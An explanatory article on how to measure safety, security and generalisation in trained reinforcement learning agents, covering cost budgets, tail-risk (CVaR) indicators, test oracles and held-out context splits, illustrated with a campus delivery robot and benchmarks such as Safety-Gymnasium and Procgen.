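# Measuring and reporting safety, security and generalisation in trained reinforcement learning agents

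## What is measured when a trained agent is evaluated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used this method to build agents that play games, control robots and drive cars.

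Average reward is only part of the evidence needed to decide whether a trained agent is fit for use. An agent with an excellent average may still occasionally run into people, fail in a building it did not encounter in training, or hit a wall because someone tampered with its camera image. Evaluators therefore run the trained agent many times and use those runs to compute indicators, which are numbers that represent properties such as safety, security or the ability to cope with new conditions.

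### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels across a university campus is an example of a trained agent. Every second it receives an observation (camera images, its position, its speed) and responds with an action, such as steering or braking. Its designers have set the reward at +100 for handing over the parcel, −1 for every second and −20 for hitting a person. An episode is one complete run, which starts when the robot leaves the depot and ends at delivery or after 200 seconds, whichever comes first. The policy, written $\pi$, is the trained rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and it stays fixed during the tests.

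The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, R, P, \rho_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. $R$ gives the reward for an action in a state, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The robot seldom receives the whole state. For example, a patch of ice is part of the state even when the camera doesn't show it.

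The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and the expected return of a policy is the average of that sum over everything that chance can do:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right], \qquad s_0 \sim \rho_0,\; a_t \sim \pi,\; s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t, a_t).$$

Training often uses a $\gamma$ slightly below 1. After training, the return is easier to interpret with $\gamma = 1$, because it is then just the sum of the rewards. For example, a delivery that takes 60 seconds and harms nobody has a return of 100 − 60 = 40.

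### Why a fixed policy still has to run many times

A robot that runs the same policy twice will get different returns. Pedestrians take other paths, wheels slip, the starting position shifts a little, and some policies choose their actions at random from a set of probabilities. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) removes this variation by fixing the starting state, fixing the key that determines all the simulator's pseudo-random numbers, and making the policy always take its most likely action. A test case leads to a single trajectory, meaning the full record of states, actions and rewards, only when all three conditions hold. Ordinary testing can produce far too many trajectories to run them all, so every indicator is an estimate from a sample of their distribution.

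The mean of that distribution is often a poor summary for safety, where the worst outcomes matter most. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) also reports the distribution's width and the average of its worst part (conditional value at risk, or CVaR).

Chan and colleagues distinguish this "evaluation after learning" from "evaluation during training", which uses the learning curve. A learning curve plots performance, usually the return, at intervals during training. Each point belongs to a different policy, because training keeps changing the network. The curve therefore shows how quickly and steadily an algorithm learns, but much less about the policy that will be deployed. Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, similarly separates internal measures, such as the number of episodes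 until training converges, from external ones, which concern the performance of the finished model.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), on a widely used collection of Atari games, gives a reason not to evaluate only the end product of training. It points out that reinforcement learning agents are normally supposed to keep improving with experience, and that the best policy's score alone hides any collapse along the way. This objection is serious for someone choosing a training algorithm, but less serious for someone who must approve a frozen policy, because the policies that collapsed will never be used.

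Evaluating a trained policy and evaluating the method that produced it require different kinds of repetition. Training is partly random, so repeating it with the same method but another random seed typically produces a policy that behaves differently, as Betten and colleagues note. Running one policy for a thousand test episodes therefore gives good evidence about that policy but almost none about the training method. A claim about the method, such as "this method produces safe robots", needs several training runs, each with its own test episodes.

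### Safety, generalisation and security

Three questions about a fixed policy differ in where the test conditions come from.

A safety test measures how often something unacceptable happens under ordinary conditions. For a delivery robot, these are the campus where it trained, with the usual pedestrians and weather. A generalisation test uses conditions that were absent from training, such as another campus, snow or a heavier parcel. In a security test, an opponent chooses the conditions to make the robot fail, for example by tampering with its position signal or sticking a printed pattern on a wall. A security test therefore needs a threat model, which describes what the opponent wants, knows and can change.

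A robot can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a robot stops for everybody and has never touched anyone on its home campus. On a campus with glass doors, it halts at the first door until time runs out, so it delivers nothing but keeps its perfect safety record. Another robot, trained on fifty campuses, generalises well because it delivers just as reliably on a new one, but it is unsafe because it clips a cyclist every few hundred trips on all of them. A third is safe and generalises well, but it drives down a flight of steps when somebody shifts its position signal by two metres.

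Evaluators choose the source of the test conditions separately from what they measure, so one evaluation can combine questions of safety, security and generalisation. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) examines safety in environments new to the agent, with no further learning allowed. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) scores agents on unseen tasks by the percentage of violations of a "certificate", a function learned from demonstrations that should stay at or above zero and fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches its goal. A lower percentage counts as better generalisation, and the score does not include reward.

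### What authors mean by "robustness"

Much of the literature uses "robustness" for both generalisation and security. Xu and colleagues divide their survey into robustness, safety and generalisability, and put natural uncertainty and deliberate attack together under robustness. The formula they give for robust training asks for the policy with the best worst case. Once the policy is fixed, what remains of it is

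$$\min_{U \in \mathcal{F}} J(\pi, U),$$

where $U$ is whatever is uncertain (for the robot, perhaps the friction of the ground) and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of values it may take. A generalisation test usually estimates an average over new conditions instead, $\mathbb{E}_{U \sim D}[J(\pi, U)]$, with $D$ a distribution over the same set. The minimum can never exceed the average. A good worst case thus guarantees a good average, provided that the evaluator really found the worst case. A good average guarantees nothing about an opponent who gets to choose where to pour water on the path.

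*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for testing policies, treats random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack because both expose the policy's sensitivity to particular inputs. This makes sense for the tool, since the same code can inject either. It would be misleading when interpreting results, however, because random noise will rarely produce the one disturbance that an attacker would search for.

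Other authors treat robustness differently. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark, uses the term in the security sense, to mean resistance to adversarial perturbation. Nkhumise (2026), in *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, studies robustness as a way to capture some aspects of generalisation, which is hard to measure directly.

An earlier review by Pullum covered 248 papers, 169 of them on robustness, 76 on stability and 3 on resilience, and found "little agreement" on what these terms mean. Pullum settled on stability as a property of the learning algorithm (a small change in the training data yields a similar model) and robustness as a property of the model (it performs well even under unusual conditions that strain its designers' assumptions). Those definitions have not become standard. In *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), for example,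 stability concerns how far an agent's behaviour changes when someone rewords its instructions without changing their meaning. To interpret "robust" in a test report, a reader needs to know who chose the conditions and whether the number is an average or a worst case.

### The four parts of an indicator

A figure such as "2% collisions" is incomplete as it stands. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, makes the case for public rankings of agents built on language models, and the reasoning carries over to robots with little change. Huang borrows the statistician's term "estimand" for the quantity that a score is supposed to estimate, and asks for it alongside the target population, the calculation and the rule for drawing a conclusion. For a single agent that comes to four parts: the quantity of interest, the test distribution, the estimator and the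 acceptance threshold. For the delivery robot they might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| | Safety | Generalisation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Chance of hitting a person during a delivery | Delivery rate on training campuses minus delivery rate on new ones | Chance of hitting a person while an opponent alters the camera images |
| Test distribution | Ordinary deliveries on the home campus | Deliveries on training campuses and on campuses held out of training | Ordinary deliveries, with image changes up to a fixed size |
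| Estimator | Share of test episodes with a collision | Difference between two shares | Share of episodes with a collision under the strongest attack the testers found |
| Acceptance threshold | At most 0.5% | At most 5 percentage points | At most 1% |

The test distribution can decide a comparison by itself. Say that policy A hits someone on 1% of dry deliveries and 6% of wet ones, while policy B does so on 2% of either. If nine deliveries in ten are dry, A's overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%, and A looks safer than B. If half are wet, A's rate is 3.5% and B wins. Nothing about the policies has changed. Huang's remedy is to state the target mix and weight the results to match it:

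$$\hat{\psi} = \sum_x w_x\, \hat{p}_x,$$

where $\hat{p}_x$ is the observed rate in condition $x$ and $w_x$ is the share of that condition in the target. The remedy has a limit. If nobody ever ran A in the wet, no weighting can supply the missing rate, and the evaluator must either narrow the claim to dry days or leave the comparison open.

The evaluator should also decide, before seeing the data, whether a limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. Either choice is defensible, but they can lead to different verdicts. Twenty collisions in 1,000 episodes give an estimated collision rate of 2%, with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. If the limit is 2.5%, the agent passes on the estimate but fails on the upper end of the interval.

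When comparing two agents, Huang declares a winner only if the interval for the difference excludes zero and the difference reaches a stated practical margin, by default two percentage points of success rate. That default would be useless for collisions, since the whole collision rate may be smaller than the margin.

### Returns, failures and the test oracle

Evaluators compute reward-based indicators, such as the mean return or the drop in return under attack, from returns. They compute failure-based indicators, such as the share of episodes with a collision, from events that someone has declared unacceptable.

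The two can disagree even when the reward includes a penalty for harm. The careful delivery above took 60 seconds and had a return of 40. A robot that cuts through a crowd in 30 seconds and knocks someone over has a return of 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. Raising the penalty from 20 to 200 does not fix this, because a policy that always takes the shortcut and hits someone on one trip in ten still averages 100 − 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 50.

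*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) defines functional faults and reward faults. An episode has a functional fault if it contains a state that breaks a requirement, whatever the reward. It has a reward fault if its return falls below a set threshold. The paper's example is a car on a highway that earns reward for driving above 60 miles per hour. If the car drives at 25, it commits a reward fault but, by the paper's definition, endangers nobody. A car that ignores stop signs may arrive early with a high return. The share of episodes with a reward fault is a reward-based indicator, even though it resembles a failure count, because it is calculated from returns alone.

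Failure-based indicators need a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an episode counts as a failure. Betten and colleagues write it as a function of the trajectory:

$$O(x, \pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x, \pi)) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The evaluator runs policy $\pi$ on test case $x$, applies the testing criterion $TC$ to the resulting trajectory, and records 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. In an example from Gross and colleagues, a simulated spaceship starts at a high altitude with little fuel, and $TC$ checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

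The rule for the delivery robot is harder to write than the formula suggests, because it must specify whether a pedestrian walking into the stationary robot counts as a safety failure, and whether a parcel that never arrives does. *EAST* (2026), a method for injecting faults into simulated robots, puts ordinary task failure in a separate category, and still records safety violations in runs where the robot completes its task. The oracle should also read the simulator's true state, because a sensor attack falsifies the robot's own observations. Where some violations are worse than others, evaluators can replace the yes-or-no verdict with a cumulative cost and a permitted budget.

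Some test cases are impossible for any policy to pass. If a child runs out one metre ahead of a robot that needs two metres to stop, the collision is not evidence about the policy's choices from that moment on. Betten and colleagues keep a test case only if at least one policy in their set has passed it. This rule is sensible for finding flaws and comparing policies, but an estimate of how often people get hurt should include the unavoidable collisions.

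Sometimes nobody can write down the correct outcome, which software testers call the oracle problem. Gross and colleagues describe metamorphic testing, which gets around this problem by having the tester state how the behaviour should change when the input changes. For example, a spaceship should use more thrust under stronger gravity, and a delivery robot should start braking earlier when its parcel is heavier. A policy that breaks such a relation has a fault, but one that satisfies it may still behave wrongly on both inputs.

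## Measuring safety under ordinary operating conditions

Evaluators must define harm before they can count it, because the definition determines which indicators make sense. If the delivery robot drives down a flight of steps and breaks, the episode ends. This is a terminal failure, and a yes or no for each episode is enough to record it. Driving on a cycle path is tolerable for two seconds but not for two minutes, so it makes more sense to assign a cost to each second and add up the costs. A side effect is damage that nobody thought to mention, such as a flattened flower bed.

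### Side effects on the surroundings

Side effects are hard to measure because nobody can list them all beforehand. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced an early test for them. The agent moves around a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on its eight neighbours. It earns reward for building patterns in marked places and for removing red patterns. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

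To score the damage, the evaluator runs each level once with the agent and once with nobody acting. After each run, the evaluator samples 1,000 states and maps how often each type of cell occupies each position. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is roughly how much has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. An agent that leaves the green patterns alone scores zero.

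The run without the agent is the important part of this design because it shows which changes happen by themselves. Comparing the final board with the starting board would take less computation, but it would attribute those changes to the agent, like blaming the robot for leaves that fell during its delivery. The evaluator therefore needs a simulator that can replay the episode without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley use the measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to spare only the cells that the test examines.

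### Costs and budgets

The commoner approach is to name the harms in advance and attach a cost to each. The mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a budget $d_i$ for each of them to the ordinary Markov decision process. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, state the goal as the highest expected return among the policies that keep every expected cost within its budget:

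$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

When each constraint has its own budget, a robot cannot offset time on the cycle path by staying off the flower beds. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a safety mechanism may enforce one constraint while increasing another risk. Adding all the costs into a single total could hide that increase.

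Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated tasks built on this model. In the navigation tasks, a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. It incurs cost for entering hazards (marked danger zones) or touching objects such as vases and pillars. In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running and incurs cost for speeding.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses these tasks with episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. A navigation step costs one unit for each type of violation in progress, and a velocity step costs one unit if the robot is over the speed limit. A robot may therefore spend 25 steps of a full episode, or 2.5% of it, inside a hazard. This budget is a benchmark setting. On a real campus, somebody would have to justify the budget, and for hitting people it would presumably be zero, so any cost would make the episode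 a violation.

Discounting can change how much cost a budget allows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that incurs one unit of cost at each of 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 100 and an undiscounted cost of 1,000. Tetteh and Fleming use discounted figures in training but evaluate with undiscounted totals.

### Six indicators from the same episodes

Suppose an evaluator runs $N$ episodes. Let $c_{i,t}$ be the cost at step $t$ of episode $i$, $T_i$ the number of steps in that episode, $C_i$ its total cost and $d$ the budget. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

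| Indicator | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ |
| Violation rate per episode | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ |
| Violation rate per time step | $\sum_i \sum_t \mathbf{1}[c_{i,t} > 0] \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ |
| Violation magnitude | $\sum_i \max(0, C_i - d) \,/\, \sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$ |
| Largest violation | $\max_{i,t} c_{i,t}$ |
| CVaR of cost | Mean of the $\alpha N$ largest values of $C_i$ |

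Bista gives the per-step rate and the largest violation for a single episode, and the table extends them to many. The per-episode rate and the magnitude follow Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. The last row is the sample version of conditional value at risk, whose exact definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

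where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes stays at or below. Tetteh and Fleming use $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst tenth. The notation varies: Bista writes CVaR with the subscript 0.95 for the worst 5%, so a reader has to check which end the number refers to.

Tetteh and Fleming illustrate the problem with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. This is policy A in the table below, and policies B, C and D are invented for comparison. The budget is 25, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each violating step adds one unit of cost.

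| Policy | Episode costs | Mean cost | Violating episodes | Violating steps | Magnitude | CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 10% | 1% | 75 | 100 |
| B | All at 20 | 20 | 0% | 2% | None | 20 |
| C | All at 26 | 26 | 100% | 2.6% | 1 | 26 |
| D | 99 at 0, 1 at 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 975 | 100 |

Mean cost makes A look twice as good as B, although A incurs four times the budget on one trip in ten and B never exceeds it. The per-step rate is misleading in the same way because it also ignores how violations cluster. The per-episode rate reveals the problem with A, but it makes C look disastrous for exceeding the budget by a single unit. The mean magnitude of violations shows that C's overspending is small, but it does not measure how often violations happen. It can also rise when a policy becomes safer, because removing only the mild violations raises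 the average of those that remain.

CVaR clearly distinguishes A from B but not from D, whose one catastrophic episode averages with nine harmless ones to the same 100. The largest violation doesn't distinguish A from D either, because every violating step here costs one unit. It is more useful for costs that vary in size, such as the force of an impact. With one-unit costs, the evaluator can report the largest episode total (100 for A, 1,000 for D), though this number tends to grow with the number of episodes.

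Trained agents can stay within a cost budget on average and still exceed it in many episodes. For policies that had finished training on a simulated swimming robot, Zhang and colleagues report four mean costs between 16.8 and 22.4, all within the budget of 25. The same policies exceeded the budget in 12% to 38% of episodes. The policy that exceeded it in 38% of episodes had a lower mean cost (21.3) than one that exceeded it in 28% (22.4).

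The violation rate and magnitude also set an upper bound on mean cost, which can be used to check published figures. Mean cost cannot exceed $d$ plus the rate times the magnitude, because episodes within budget can only lower the mean. For one method on a race-car task, Zhang and colleagues report a violation rate of 84.4%, a magnitude of 30.2 and a mean cost of 53.4 during training. With $d = 25$, the bound is 25 + 0.844 × 30.2 = 50.5, which is below the reported mean. Their magnitudes therefore appear to be averages over all episodes, although their definition covers only violating episodes.

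How bad can the tail be when the mean is within budget? Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, derive a bound. Apart from a term for estimation error, a mean budget of $d$ only guarantees

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{d}{\alpha}.$$

Episode costs are never negative, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes can account for the entire mean. With a mean-cost budget of 25, a policy can therefore average 250 over its worst tenth of episodes and still comply. Keswani and colleagues train their agent against CVaR for this reason, but their main results table lists mean episode cost.

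### Tail costs of standard safe-learning algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail of the distribution of episode costs is for five standard algorithms. Three of them (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) subtract a cost penalty from the objective of an ordinary learning algorithm. The penalty's weight rises while the mean cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update. All five constrain expected cost, so they do not distinguish between two policies with the same mean cost, even if the costs are distributed differently across episodes.

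The tests used three navigation tasks: PointGoal1, PointButton1 and PointGoal2, a harder version of PointGoal1. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes, always taking its mean action, and every episode had a new layout. Tetteh and Fleming computed the statistics for each training run and then averaged them across runs.

| Task | Algorithm | CVaR, worst tenth | CVaR as multiple of budget | Mean cost | Return | Training runs |
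|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 110 | 4.4 | 47 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 116 | 4.6 | 48 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 134 | 5.4 | 52 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 139 | 5.6 | 19 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 229 | 9.2 | 55 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 350 | 14.0 | 87 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 455 | 18.2 | 51 | 0.0 | 1 |
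| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 246 | 9.8 | 86 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 353 | 14.1 | 79 | 5.2 | 2 |

All nine entries had tail costs above the budget, ranging from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. CPO's mean cost of 19 would pass, but its worst tenth averaged 139, which accounts for about 13.9 of those 19 units. The other eight entries already fail on mean cost, but CVaR ranks them differently. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian has a much lower mean cost than TRPO-Lagrangian (51 against 87) but a worse tail (455 against 350).

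These figures support the claim that large tails occur, but they are weak evidence for ranking the algorithms. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms, and each entry is based on one to four training runs. Each run's CVaR is an average of just ten episodes, so it needs a confidence bound.

The obvious response to a bad tail is to tighten the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of doing this:

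- **Feasibility gating** trains a separate network to predict whether a violation lies ahead, and gives up on reward where it predicts one.
- **Budget as state** shows the agent how much of its budget is left and replaces its reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
- **A tail-driven penalty** sets the weight on cost from the ten most recent training episodes, using their CVaR or a similar statistic.
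- **A quantile critic** estimates the whole distribution of future cost for each action and penalises the upper end.

In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, none of the methods worked on the navigation tasks. As the pressure to reduce cost increased, return fell towards zero, but tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above roughly 130. On PointButton1, where they repeated the two tail-aware methods, it stayed between 200 and 420. They suggest that the hazards may sit where the robot has to go to do its task, so penalising cost also discourages the task. The archive holds 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and a single seed. The main comparison on PointGoal1 covers 17 tested policies, one of which is unconstrained.

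The velocity tasks gave the opposite result. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,146 and a tail cost of 581. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had a tail cost of zero and a return of 2,868, about 9% less. It kept the tail within budget in every training run on three of the four velocity tasks and in four of five runs on the last, where the fifth run had a tail cost of 28.3. On four navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget in every run.

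The type of task seems more likely than OQ-SAC itself to explain the safe tails. Two simplified versions of OQ-SAC also had safe tails on the two velocity tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them. So did ordinary SAC-Lagrangian when its training target was 10 or 5 instead of 25, although that comparison used one seed. A runner controls its own speed and can easily stay just under the limit, whereas a robot surrounded by hazards may have no easy way round them. But the tail was controlled on all of the velocity tasks and none of the navigation tasks, so the experiments don't show which difference between the two groups matters.

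### Reading cost together with return

An agent can keep its cost low by doing nothing, like the delivery robot that halts at a glass door until time runs out. Cost therefore means little unless the evaluator considers it alongside the return or the share of tasks completed.

SafeLife shows how training can produce an agent that has few side effects but does almost none of its task. Wainwright and Eckersley penalised agents during training for every cell that differed from its starting state. On levels where the task was to remove patterns amid random growth, an agent trained without the penalty completed 76% of its task and had a side-effect score of 0.28 on green patterns, where lower is safer. With a penalty weight of 1.0, the agent completed 29% and scored 0.10. With a weight of 1.5, it completed 1% and scored 0.01, and its episodes ran to the time limit.

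An agent that does little can still be unsafe, though. At a penalty weight of 0.5, agents on the same levels destroyed most of the natural growth because doing so brought the board closer to its starting state. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a mild penalty cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 3.4% without reducing the damage to green patterns. The SAC-Lagrangian policy on PointGoal2 also had a return of zero and the worst tail in the table. A robot that achieves nothing can still stay in a hazard for hundreds of steps, and in Tetteh and Fleming's recordings, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches.

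A further test by Tetteh and Fleming combines most of these problems. They trained an agent on PointGoal1 with only two hazards, using a single seed. It stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, but its return was −0.4 and the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 116. With one hazard, the agent stayed within budget in 90% of episodes, its return was 27.9, and the worst tenth had an average cost of 41. The second agent is clearly preferable, but ranking by per-episode violation rate places it below the first.

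Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare tail costs only between policies with similar returns on the same task, or at "held return". They also recommend reporting how often safe episodes occur and the return in those episodes. For the delivery robot, the simplest such measure is the share of trips that both deliver the parcel and stay within budget. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's recorded episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return.

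Running a do-nothing policy through the same test is an easy precaution. Bista recommends running do-nothing, random and deliberately bad policies before training to find bugs in the simulator. The do-nothing policy also gives the evaluator a reference point. If a trained agent's cost and return are both close to those of the do-nothing policy, its low cost doesn't show that it has learned to do the task safely. Measuring both also matters under attack, because an opponent may raise the cost while leaving the return almost unchanged.

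Some robots have a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions before they reach the motors. The measured safety costs then depend on both the policy and the filter. Bista advises logging the executed action and the intervention, and an evaluator needs that log to distinguish a safe policy from an unsafe one that the filter frequently corrects.

### Hazard indicators for single states

All the indicators so far describe whole episodes or their steps after the fact. Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, rate individual states instead. Let $h_l(f_k \mid s)$ be the probability that an agent starting in state $s$ reaches the failure state $f_k$ within $l$ steps. Their Hazard Indicator adds these probabilities over all failure states, and their Risk Indicator first weights each by the cost $w_k$ of that failure:

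$$H_l(s) = \sum_k h_l(f_k \mid s), \qquad R_l(s) = \sum_k w_k\, h_l(f_k \mid s).$$

For example, suppose a robot on a grid stands next to a stairwell, away from the edges, and moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. Its chance of falling within one step is 1/4. Within three steps it is 21/64, or about 33%, because the robot may also move away and come back. An operator can use this probability as a warning before anything has gone wrong.

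Fiorino and colleagues tested the idea on grids of 60 cells with $l = 3$, and found that large values of $l$ make the indicator less useful. Their agents moved at random or with a fixed drift, so the results reflect how dangerous a place is more than how good a trained policy is. To rate a policy, an evaluator would have to use that policy's action probabilities. With camera images instead of 60 cells, the evaluator would also have to estimate the probabilities from many simulated runs.

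### Violations during training and afterwards

Many published violation rates are measured during training. Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the share of training episodes that exceed the budget, and the largest improvements they highlight (74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost) are also for training. On a task in which a simulated car pushes a box, their method cut the rate from 81% to 41% for agents trained with the algorithm TD3. Neither rate estimates how often the finished policy will exceed its budget, because the training episodes were run with earlier policies and include actions that the agent tried only to learn from them. Estimating that requires separate test episodes with the finished policy, like those used for the swimming-robot figures.

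Safety violations during training hurt nobody in a simulator, but they matter in their own right when an agent learns in the real world. A robot that learns on a real campus can injure someone on its first day, and being safe by the end of training does not make up for that injury.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this second case. Many methods aim to satisfy the constraint only once training has converged, but they require the policy used in every training episode $n$ to satisfy $J_C(\pi_n) \le d$. In simulation, they therefore report the largest cost violation during learning. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, starting from a policy learned from recorded drives and defining cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car's costs stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that relied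 on an average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The per-episode requirement is stricter but still concerns expected cost, so a policy can meet it in every training episode and have a tail like CPO's.

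## Measuring generalisation to conditions the agent was not trained on

A robot that stays within its cost budget on its home campus may exceed it on a campus with steeper paths. To test for this, an evaluator has to decide which conditions count as new and how much they should differ from those in training.

### Contexts and how to split them

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such tests with a contextual Markov decision process. It adds a context $c$ to the ordinary model. The context is whatever fixes one variant of the environment, such as a campus map, a friction value or the random seed from which a program builds a game level. It can change between episodes but not during one. The expected return over a set of contexts $C$ is

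$$R(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C)}\left[J(\pi, c)\right],$$

where $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return in context $c$ and $p(c \mid C)$ is the distribution of contexts within the set. The evaluator computes this average for the training contexts and again for contexts held out of training. The same formula works for success rates or costs. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the held-out contexts, although a policy with memory may still adapt within an episode, for instance after noticing that its wheels slip.

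The simplest split draws the training and test sets at random from the same source, such as 50 training campuses and ten test campuses from a list of 60. This shows whether the agent has only memorised its training campuses, but it gives little evidence about campuses unlike any on the list. To study those, the evaluator needs to control individual factors. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1.

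| Type of test | Held-out contexts | Example (friction, gravity) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Values and combinations within those covered in training | (0.7, 1) |
| Combinatorial interpolation | Each value within its trained range, but in a new combination | (0.5, 0.9) |
| Extrapolation | At least one value outside its trained range | (1.1, 1.5) |

Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, using the convex hull of the training contexts (the smallest region without dents that contains them all). Their examples don't fit that definition. The hull here contains only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so it excludes (0.5, 0.9), which adds up to 1.4. Checking each factor separately against its training range gives the classification they intend.

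Extrapolation is usually the hardest test. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard agent to behave correctly at values entirely outside its experience, so a poor result is unsurprising, but it is still important if the robot will encounter such values.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows a protocol that is now standard for this kind of test. It uses 20 training contexts, 20 test contexts inside the trained ranges and 20 outside them. Each agent runs ten episodes per context, and the results cover ten training runs. The reported score is the interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the values.

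Reporting the two test sets separately is a strength of this protocol, but 20 contexts are a small sample. If an agent fails in 5% of all contexts, the chance that the 20 include none of those failures is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Running more episodes in the same 20 contexts does not reduce that chance.

### CoinRun, Procgen and current benchmarks

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun at a time when researchers usually tested agents in the same environments where they had trained. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program builds each level from a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. After training on 100 levels, an agent with a small network solved 99.5% of them but only 66.8% of new ones. With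 16,000 training levels, the figures were 89.2% and 87.6%.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Researchers usually train an agent on 500 levels of a game, or 200 at the easy setting, and test it on the full range of levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

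Another of their experiments shows how misleading a test without new contexts can be. The researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, and in most games the agents learned to play the first several well. Randomising the order revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

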